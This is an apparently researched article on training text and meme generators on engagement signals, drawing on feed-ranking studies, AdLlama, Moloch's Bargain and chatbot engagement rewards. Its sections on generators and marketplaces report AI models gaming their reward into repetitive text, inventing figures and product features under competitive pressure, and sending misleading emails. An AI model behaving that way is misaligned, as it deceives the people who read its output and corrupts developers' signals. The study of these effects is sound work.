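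Better instructions helped some judges. When one reader asked Claude 3.7 to be completely honest and told it to expect both good and bad jokes, its score for one of Qwen's jokes fell from 6 to 3 out of 10. The experimenter tried many prompts with OpenAI's models, but none reliably brought the scores below 7 or 8. Developers in late 2026 have much stronger judges, but they would still need to check those judges against human judgments after training, because training pushes a model toward whatever its judge overrates.

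That check also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the model. Lange repeatedly trained a caption-writing model on its own captions, using automatic scores to choose the best ones. When Lange generated captions for the next round with more randomness, they grew to 2.5 times their previous length. With less randomness, they turned into a jumble of languages. The captions looked normal at the evaluation setting, which was between those two, so testing only that setting would have missed the problem.

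### Offensive jokes and humour scores

A laughter predictor can also favour offensive jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six language models complete 10,000 joke set-ups, five times each, and kept the version rated highest by a humour scorer trained on upvotes of Reddit jokes. Average humour scores were up to 7% higher for more stereotyped jokes and, for some models, up to 20% higher for more toxic ones. One model's completion combined a pun on "bar" with the stereotype of the drunk Irishman.

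The researchers chose set-ups that were harmless on their own but came from stereotyped jokes, so the models had more opportunity to offend than they would in ordinary use. Asking the models to imitate famous comedians raised the proportion of stereotyped jokes from 54.9% to 59.1%, according to an automatic classifier. Estimates of toxicity depended heavily on the method. One classifier labelled 71% of the ordinary jokes toxic, while a language model labelled only 35% toxic.

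Dogra and colleagues also examined AI-written satirical headlines that people had rated for humour, and found stereotypes up to 10% more often in the ones people found funny. The scorer's preference for stereotypes may therefore partly match a real audience's taste. Removing "haha" from the scoring copy corrects a mistake about what amuses people, but that kind of correction doesn't help when some people do enjoy the stereotype. The developer then has to decide which jokes the model shouldn't make even if people would laugh at them.

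## Social media feeds ranked by shares and reactions

Most large social media platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted reactions, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. Feed ranking is the longest-running example of optimising for shares, and researchers have tested it on real users far more thoroughly than any meme generator. It is only a partial guide to how a meme generator would behave, because a ranker chooses between existing posts and doesn't write new ones.

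### How predicted reactions become a ranking

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its For You feed. According to its notes to the code, a model predicts how likely a viewer is to react to each post, and those predictions are weighted and combined into a score. On 13 August 2026, X released more of the code, including the weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's aim of letting people judge whether the system is fair.

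According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the system gathers a few thousand posts for a viewer and makes about sixty predictions about each one. These include whether the viewer will like the post, send it to a friend or report it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(copy link) + w₃ × P("not interested") + …

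P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author, about 35 posts reach the feed.

The weights in the example below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's reading of the public code in early December 2026. The probabilities are invented. Post A is a gentle joke about an office cat, and post B mocks supporters of a party the viewer dislikes.

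| Predicted reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | 0.071 | 4% | 0.028 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 | 0.2% | −0.111 |
| Total | | | 0.060 | | 0.167 |

Post B scores nearly three times as high as Post A, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. A would come first without the points for copying the link, or if the chance of the viewer marking B "not interested" were 0.4% instead of 0.2%. The order therefore depends on small differences in the chances of rare events, which are hard to predict.

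In August, copying a link had a weight of 20 and a like had a weight of 0.5. Antipov (2026) put that ratio in the headline *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"), but it is easy to misread. The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will react, not the number of likes or shares a post already has, and rare reactions need large weights to have any influence. If a viewer is 40 times as likely to like a post as to copy its link, the two contribute equally.

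Companies also choose the weights and change them. In 2023, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like was worth half a retweet. Mick reports that X has since built a rule, not yet switched on, that would cut a stranger's post by 70% if it gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes. The code labels this "negativity". Apparently even a company that wants people to share posts suspects that many shares and few likes can be a bad sign.

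Ranking also shapes the data that a developer could later train on. People can share only the memes they see, so the log contains the most data on the kinds of meme that the ranker already places high in the feed. X's August code partly counteracted this by moving one little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place.

### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how the company planned to respond by ranking its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that gave points to each kind of reaction. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like.

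Later in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, blamed this change for the success of divisive posts. The Wall Street Journal (2021) found his email quoted in internal Facebook documents. In it, he cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti was not neutral, because BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic, but the points system did count an angry comment as a success.

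In Facebook's internal tests, the ranking change had little effect on how individual users felt. Cunningham and colleagues cite one test in which it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In a survey of 100,000 people, those with the new ranking reported the same general well-being as a group who had gone six months without it. Even so, in 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts.

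Shares seem to be a particularly poor guide to quality when a post has been reshared through a long chain of people. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that widely reshared posts tended to get low quality ratings, especially those with long reshare chains. In an undated leaked memo, Facebook staff discussed extending a measure based on this pattern from political and health posts to all posts. A colleague asked whether the pattern held outside the United States, since the data covered only that country. The pattern also might not hold for memes, because good jokes spread through long chains too.

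### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Angry posts may get more shares because people choose to follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same time to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

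The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it chose would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They made readers feel angrier, but also happier.

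For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, which would put the average algorithmic tweet above only 52% of the chronological feed. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Reactions were therefore a slightly useful guide to what people wanted overall, but a bad guide to which political tweets they wanted. A developer could probably learn more about what people want from shares of cat memes than from shares of political memes.

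Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This suggests that asking people what they want would not stop a meme generator from mocking their opponents.

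The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and the algorithm had chosen half of them, so a larger pool might have contained more civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts an earlier test by Twitter on about two million users. That test found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

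### Taking shared posts out of the feed

R Street, a US think tank, cites an estimate that reshared posts make up about a quarter of what people see on Facebook. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly chose some consenting users to receive feeds with no reshared posts for three months during the 2020 US election.

Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news afterwards, although Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this applies to other users. The researchers detected no change in political beliefs or opinions. Sharing had brought people both dubious material and useful information, so a developer who ignored shares altogether would lose some of each.

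The lack of a detectable effect on opinions is informative because the change was large and lasted for months. It fits other experiments, in which major ranking changes typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But the experiment changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still saw reshared posts, and publishers still had an incentive to write posts that people would share, so the experiment can't show how opinions would change if a whole platform stopped rewarding shares.

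A more recent study of X found lasting effects from its algorithm as a whole. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Their views did not change back after the algorithm was switched off, according to the passage quoted in *Notable links* (2026). This may be because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. The two studies differ in platform, year and method, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that shared posts alone have little effect on opinions over a few months, while a whole ranking system may have more.

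### Engagement and what people want on reflection

Even a platform designed only to please its users can fail them if it assumes that what they do is what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

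In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive side goes on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective side wants to stop. Over a whole visit, this gives:

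expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those viewed after the user had had enough. The reflective side knows about the impulsive one, so the user visits only if the net value is positive. With v at 2 and W at 1, changing the content has these effects:

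| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop viewing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts only items viewed would rate the second and third versions as similarly successful, although one doubles the value to the user and the other removes most of it. With the fourth version, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user 4 points worse off, so the user quits. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

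This is a theoretical argument, and nobody has measured p for memes. It also counts only the reflective side's wishes as what the user really wants, and someone who enjoys looking at silly pictures for half an hour might disagree. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that moreish content can be good for users. In another of their examples, such content is also more enjoyable, so engagement and value to the user rise together at first, until the drawbacks of the extra viewing outweigh the enjoyment.

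Sharing may suffer less from this problem than scrolling does, because people have to decide to forward a meme. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally found that reactions that took more effort, such as reposting with a comment, were more closely tied to whether people kept using the platform. Some of them had also found that heavily shared posts got low quality ratings. These findings are compatible, since someone can deliberately share a post that raters consider poor and still come back the next day.

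### Surveys, quality ratings and return visits

Platforms can also ask people about individual posts. Instagram asks some users whether a video was entertaining or funny, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Because the company chooses whom to ask, the most active users have less influence over the answers than over share counts. The developer of a meme generator could ask a small random sample of viewers the same question and check whether the memes they call funny are the ones people share.

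Survey answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters, because people tend to give four or five out of five, and almost anything mildly pleasant can pass as "worth your time". Still, when Facebook added predicted answers to that question to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

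A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible policy, but it means the survey results partly reflect the company's own judgement.

Paid raters can score the quality of some posts, and a model learns to score the rest. Two examples in Cunningham and colleagues' review suggest that the benefits of such ratings can take months or years to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases,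 a short test would have favoured ranking without the quality measures. With jokes, choosing the raters is the harder problem, since a panel that dislikes crude humour would train the model to avoid it for everyone.

Retention, or whether people keep coming back, reflects regret that a share count misses, though it may do so late. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who gains 1 from each visit is as likely to return as one who gains 10. Retention is also slow to measure, and platforms would need many large, long experiments to learn which weights improve it. It is not always evidence against ranking by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of views that went to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably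 because the usual rankings also included quality measures.

Negative feedback is rare but useful. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it added a prediction of dislike to its ranking, the "worth your time" score rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8% to 10%. A "not funny" button could similarly help the developer of a meme model, even if few people pressed it.

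### Coordinated and automated sharing

All these signals become less reliable when people react in order to manipulate them. Shares are especially easy to corrupt because they are rare. Suppose memes C and D each reach 5,000 real people, who share C 50 times and D 30 times. The share rates are 1% and 0.6%, so C should win the preference pair. Someone then uses 40 automated accounts to view and share D, which raises it to 70 shares from 5,040 views, a rate of 1.4%. D now wins, even though fewer than 1% of its viewers were fake. Correcting for exposure doesn't help, because the fake accounts add almost no views.

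On a live platform, early fake shares may also lead the ranker to show D to more real people, some of whom will share it. X's formula gives some protection because it uses each viewer's predicted reactions instead of a running total. But the model that makes those predictions learns from past behaviour, so coordinated shares could affect its training, just as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could.

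People can also exploit the signal by copying posts that have already done well. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted content that had already drawn high engagement. Real people shared these posts, so a filter for fake accounts would not have caught the posts. A generator trained on these shares would learn which material is worth copying but little about how to make new material.

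Other accounts simply ask for shares. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned in 2023 that publishing a ranking formula could help people game it. X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick reports that, according to X's notes on the code, a post labelled for share-baiting gets no points for predicted shares, but Mick couldn't confirm that this final step was active. The same rule would be useful in training, because a generator can easily learn to write captions like "send this to someone who needs it".

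Platforms can also defend themselves by capping how much one user's feedback counts, giving less weight to accounts with a history of coordinated behaviour, or favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. These measures disadvantage small communities. Twenty friends who share every joke about their hobby can look a lot like a coordinated network, and their jokes will never appeal to a broad audience.

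### Choosing posts and making them

A ranker can only choose from posts that already exist. If it overrates memes that flatter the viewer, it will fill the feed with them until it has shown all the ones people have made. A generator trained on the same predictions of shares and reactions can produce thousands more and move towards whichever score highest. Some will be unlike anything in the training data, and the predictions are least reliable for those.

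Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast supply of content to a host who can engineer crisps to make guests eat as many as possible. The comparison fits a generative model much better than a ranker, because a ranker can only choose from content that someone else has made.

The supply of posts in a feed changes as publishers learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it. Milli and colleagues note that their audit could not measure this effect because it captured a single point in time. A generator can test thousands of captions in an hour, while a human author can test only a few posts a day. Human authors may also avoid the kind of post that does best because of their reputations, a concern that doesn't limit a generator. Ranking weights that produce a tolerable feed from human posts could therefore still produce bad memes when a generator is trained against them.

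## Text trained on clicks and on a simulated audience

Two studies show what can happen when developers train a text generator on an audience's reactions. Meta trained a model called AdLlama on clicks by real Facebook users and tested it on the platform, but didn't report whether the model's advertisements were true. Two Stanford University researchers checked their models' output for false claims, but their audience was 20 characters simulated by a language model.

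### How AdLlama learned from clicks

Facebook advertisers can enter a text and receive AI-written variations. They can edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of each advertisement. The first model behind this feature imitated rewrites that followed instructions such as "make actionable". Jiang and colleagues wanted a model that wrote texts people would click on. They took their data from an older tool, in which advertisers wrote several texts themselves and Facebook tried them all.

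This gave them about 7 million pairs of texts that differed only in wording, each text with at least 2,000 views.

Pairs probably worked better than raw click rates for the same reason that HUMOR compares captions only within a template, though the researchers don't explain the result. A model can predict raw rates fairly well by learning which kinds of business get the most clicks, without learning why one text got more clicks than another for the same business.

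The finished reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes were probably errors in the data. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, the worse one will have the higher measured rate about 29% of the time after 2,000 views each. If all the pairs were like this, a model that always identified the better text would score only 71%, and a score of 57% would mean that the model identified it about two-thirds of the time. The real pairs varied in their number of views and in how close their true click rates were, so the model's true accuracy can't be calculated exactly.

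Jiang and colleagues then trained the text generator with PPO. Besides the usual KL penalty, they subtracted α × length from the reward, with length measured in tokens (words or word fragments). This was to counteract the drift towards longer texts, which the reward model presumably scored higher. If α is 0.01, an extra 50 tokens lower the reward by 0.5 points. The longer text makes up for this only if the reward model gives it at least a 62% chance of beating the shorter one.

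The penalties did not prevent reward hacking. The reward kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose a version from before that point, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

### Ten weeks on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built on. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. AdLlama very probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7% to 13%. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, put the increase at 13%.

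Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, although the number of advertisements hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The increase also makes the click result harder to interpret. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that do best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more variations to choose from rather than from better writing. The trial can't separate the two effects because it measured each advertiser's combined results, including texts that AdLlama had no part in.

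The researchers did not report purchases, truthfulness or the satisfaction of the people who saw the advertisements. They acknowledge that the click rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The missing data on truthfulness is a more serious gap, because AdLlama started from a model trained on both human-written and AI-written examples, and the researchers note that the AI-written ones contained more invented details. They don't say whether reinforcement learning made AdLlama invent more details or fewer.

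Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. They know their products and can catch false claims, though they also profit from clicks. A meme generator that posts straight to a feed would lack even this check.

### Noisy clicks and lost variety

Clicks are much less informative when each text has few views. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO to write product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform. The model ranked 52.3% of test pairs correctly when its training pairs came from products with at most 100 views, and 57.6% when they came from products with more than 500 views. An early version, trained on 50,000 pairs, beat the human-written titles for only 42.1% of products.

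To fix this, they ran every comparison twice, on two separate groups of users. A pair counted fully in training if the same title won in both groups, and half as much if it didn't. Pairs with a bigger difference in click rate also counted more. In a two-week test, this raised the model's lead over human-written titles from 3.5% more clicks to 4.8%. Across the whole platform the lead was smaller, with 1.11% more clicks and 1.02% more revenue per thousand views.

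Someone training on meme shares could split each meme's viewers into two random halves and check whether the same caption gets more shares in both. The check would matter more for shares than for clicks, because people share less often than they click. If 0.4% of viewers share a meme, 500 views yield two shares on average, and one person who shares often can determine which caption gets more.

Shops care more about revenue than clicks, but rewarding a model for business results can still make its writing worse. *RELATE* (2026) describes an advertising model whose reward included CTCVR, a measure that usually combines clicks with purchases. Including CTCVR improved business results but reduced the texts' variety and semantic quality. Adding a reward for variety restored some of the lost variety.

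### Training on 20 imaginary readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested them on another 1,024.

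In the social media task, the model had to write two posts for each article, each meant to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then acted as 20 simulated users and chose which post each would like. The users' personas came from a collection of dialogue characters that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

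El and Zou trained on these choices in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the post that most of the simulated users preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to imitate both. It discards the other post.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each simulated user thought of the two posts. A vote applies to the whole post, whereas a comment may reveal which part of it worked.

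Neither method uses a separate reward model. Text feedback worked better for Qwen's posts, which won 57.5% of comparisons against the untrained model's. El and Zou call the 7.5 points above 50% the excess win rate. Their abstract describes it as a "7.5% engagement boost", but it measures only how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's posts, so it doesn't mean that 7.5% more people would like or share them.

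The larger GPT-4o then checked whether each post contained figures that were not in the article. El and Zou call such figures disinformation, although the word usually implies an intent to deceive. The check would flag a true figure from another source and miss an invented quotation. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no number, the post from rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the one from text feedback gave 80.

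To see whether the results depended on the characters, El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the percentage of posts flagged for unsupported figures.

| Model and simulated audience | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, characters | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
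| Llama, characters | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

### What "188.6% more disinformation" means

The headline figure comes from the first row, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The rate almost tripled, but only because it started so low. If it had started at 20%, the same 3.1-point rise would have meant 16% more disinformation. Llama's rate fell by 29% with the same training, but Llama still ended up with more flagged posts than Qwen.

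The starting rate is also uncertain. Untrained Qwen scored 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, even though the choice of audience can't affect a model that hasn't been trained on it. A rate of 4.79% is 77% higher than 2.70%. From either starting rate, the increase is larger than chance would usually produce.

The rest of the table gives little support for a general rule. Training raised the rate of unsupported figures in three of the eight cases and lowered it in five. El and Zou acknowledge that their results for disinformation depend on the audience. Populist language in campaign statements changed more consistently, increasing in all eight cases. With the original audience, rejection fine-tuning raised the share of Qwen's statements that contained it from 26.7% to 30.0%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose every time, but from such a low level that most of the increases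 could be due to chance. With rejection fine-tuning, the number of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from about nine in 1,024 to about 15.

Two of the headline comparisons in El and Zou's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% figure comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The social media figures all come from one model.

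Even for that model, most of the improvement must have come from changes to the writing other than invented figures. The additional flagged posts make up 3.1% of all posts. If they won every comparison instead of half, they would add about 1.6 points to the win rate, out of a gain of 7.5 points.

Training may have taught Qwen to write more specific posts. A post that gives a death toll is more vivid than one that mentions "many" victims, and a model that gives more numbers will get more of them wrong even if its error rate stays the same. The simulated users couldn't catch these errors because they saw only the two posts, not the article. If so, a developer could discard posts with unsupported figures before training and keep most of the gain. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but they didn't test this.

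### Would real people choose the same text?

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch in each pair would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 25 of them, so the true margin of error is larger than their calculation implies.

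The participants probably saw very little deception, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches as misrepresentation. The test is therefore good evidence that people preferred the trained model's style, but it can't show whether they prefer false claims. El and Zou didn't test the social media posts on people, and they note that real users may know enough to punish a fabrication.

A simulated audience can be accurate on average and still predict poorly how people will respond to individual texts. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, showing randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. They asked a version of Qwen3-8B, from the same family as El and Zou's model, which of two headlines it would click on. It picked the one with more clicks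 53.7% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier tests, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model, was right 72.1% of the time without such training.

These scores are not comparable with AdLlama's 57%, because Jung and An tested only pairs with a clear winner. But they show that a model can predict reactions much better after training on real ones than when it is only asked to imagine a reader. Using personas didn't help much. On 600 of the pairs, a set of personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 71.0%, while Opus without personas scored 70.2%.

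Some of the simulated readers' mistakes were systematic. Upworthy's real readers tended to click less on headlines with a question mark, but the untrained Qwen model favored them. A generator trained on that model's rewards would learn to write more headlines with question marks.

Jung and An also tried to predict which short videos had many likes per view, a task closer to judging memes. Given the title, category and a description of four frames, a model trained on likes was right 79.1% of the time and Sonnet 5.5 was right 61.7% of the time. Neither approach predicted how long people watched a video much better than guessing. Jung and An mention that a predictor trained on real behaviour could serve as a reward model, but they haven't tried it. The *New Yorker* experiments are a reason for caution, because Lange's humour judge was fairly accurate on human captions but still gave high scores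 to "sorry".

### Real reactions and false claims

No direct replication of El and Zou's experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026, but some related work from that year fills part of the gap between the two studies.

*KARMA* (2026) comes closest, because its reward model learned from karma given by real Reddit users. The researchers tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. With the "benign" version of the reward, scores fell for all six models. With the "toxic" version, three scores fell and three rose. Two of the models that improved differ greatly in size but ended with almost identical scores, so training may have broken them instead of making them more truthful.

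The researchers suggest that Reddit users may reward misconceptions, or that PPO may have made the models forget things they knew. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) offers another explanation. Models trained only to imitate posts from Reddit or from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful by similar amounts. Social media text can therefore make a model less accurate even when the training doesn't reward popularity. To show that the reward is responsible, a developer would need to compare the model with one trained on the same posts without the karma.

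Models can also invent facts in a competitive setting without any training on an audience. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on AI agents that ran competing businesses and emailed each other. A classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, although the researchers had done nothing to provoke such emails.

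The most direct evidence about shares comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) compares posts by the same influencers and finds that those an automated system flagged for distorted rhetoric got about 20% more reposts and 22% more likes. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and they can't rule out that the flagged posts covered more popular subjects. Human annotators almost never agreed with the system about one type of distortion. If the pattern is real, preference pairs built from reposts would favour the distorted post somewhat more often than not, and a generator could learn to mislead without being asked to.

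The AdLlama study and *Moloch's Bargain* suggest that a generator trained for shares would probably get more of them than an imitation model, if the developer had enough data and stopped training in time. It might also become less truthful, which the developer couldn't detect from share counts. How often that would happen is unknown, because the AdLlama study didn't report truthfulness and *Moloch's Bargain* found that the effect depended on the model and the audience.

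In most memes, an invented number does no harm. A caption about a meeting that lasted 900 hours is an exaggeration, and a filter that removed it would ruin the joke. But in memes about news, health or politics, readers can mistake a made-up figure for fact. A developer could require the claims in those memes to match a source before counting their shares as a reward.

Complaints offer another possible signal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace in which AI sellers wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the sellers invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to be honest. The researchers then lowered each seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, according to this formula:

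penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − τ)

The threshold τ allows for customers who complain by mistake. If it is 7.5%, a seller with a complaint rate of 12% is penalized only for the 4.5 points above the threshold, and a seller with a rate of 7% is not penalized at all. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers check less. Sellers invented much less when the penalty reduced their sales and a short note prompted them to reconsider what they had done.

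Yang and colleagues changed the sellers' instructions and incentives without training the models, but a developer could subtract a similar penalty from a meme's reward when users report it as false. Setting τ would be harder for political memes, because people also report jokes about their own side. The penalty also wouldn't deter false figures that readers believe, since they would have no reason to report them.

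## Chatbots trained on user approval and conversation length

Chatbot developers get far more feedback from each user than advertisers get from each person who sees an ad. An advertiser learns little beyond whether the person clicked, while a chatbot user reacts to almost every message by answering it, asking for a different version, tapping thumbs up or down, or leaving. Each person's messages are also input to the chatbot, so training can teach it to please different people in different ways.

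### Chai's engagement rewards

Chai is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how its developers trained on engagement. The work is now history, because the chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model far weaker than today's. But it shows how much depends on which reaction a developer chooses to reward. The developers tried three:

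- A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, and as bad if it was one of the last before the user left.
- A reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to make the chatbot write it again, and as good otherwise.
- The app asked for a rating of one to four stars on 5% of replies, and a reply counted as good if it got enough stars.

For each signal, they trained a small reward model to predict whether a reply would count as good. The app then used best-of-N selection, which sends the highest-scoring of several replies (usually four) and leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

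Star ratings helped least, perhaps because 84% of them were four stars. With the continuation signal and enough data, conversations became about 50% longer, and the developers reported increases of up to 70%. They also ran a 30-day test with new users, comparing three reward models with no reward model and measuring retention as the proportion of users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
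|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not differ, but both are well above the first. Users may keep typing because a message confused them, whereas asking for another version is closer to a complaint. Conversation length also depends on things other than the writing. When the developers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

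Irvine and colleagues assumed that people stay longer and come back because they enjoy the conversation, so someone who returns every evening out of loneliness counts as a success in all three rows. They didn't test whether the conversations left users better off.

### Companion chatbots in 2025 and 2026

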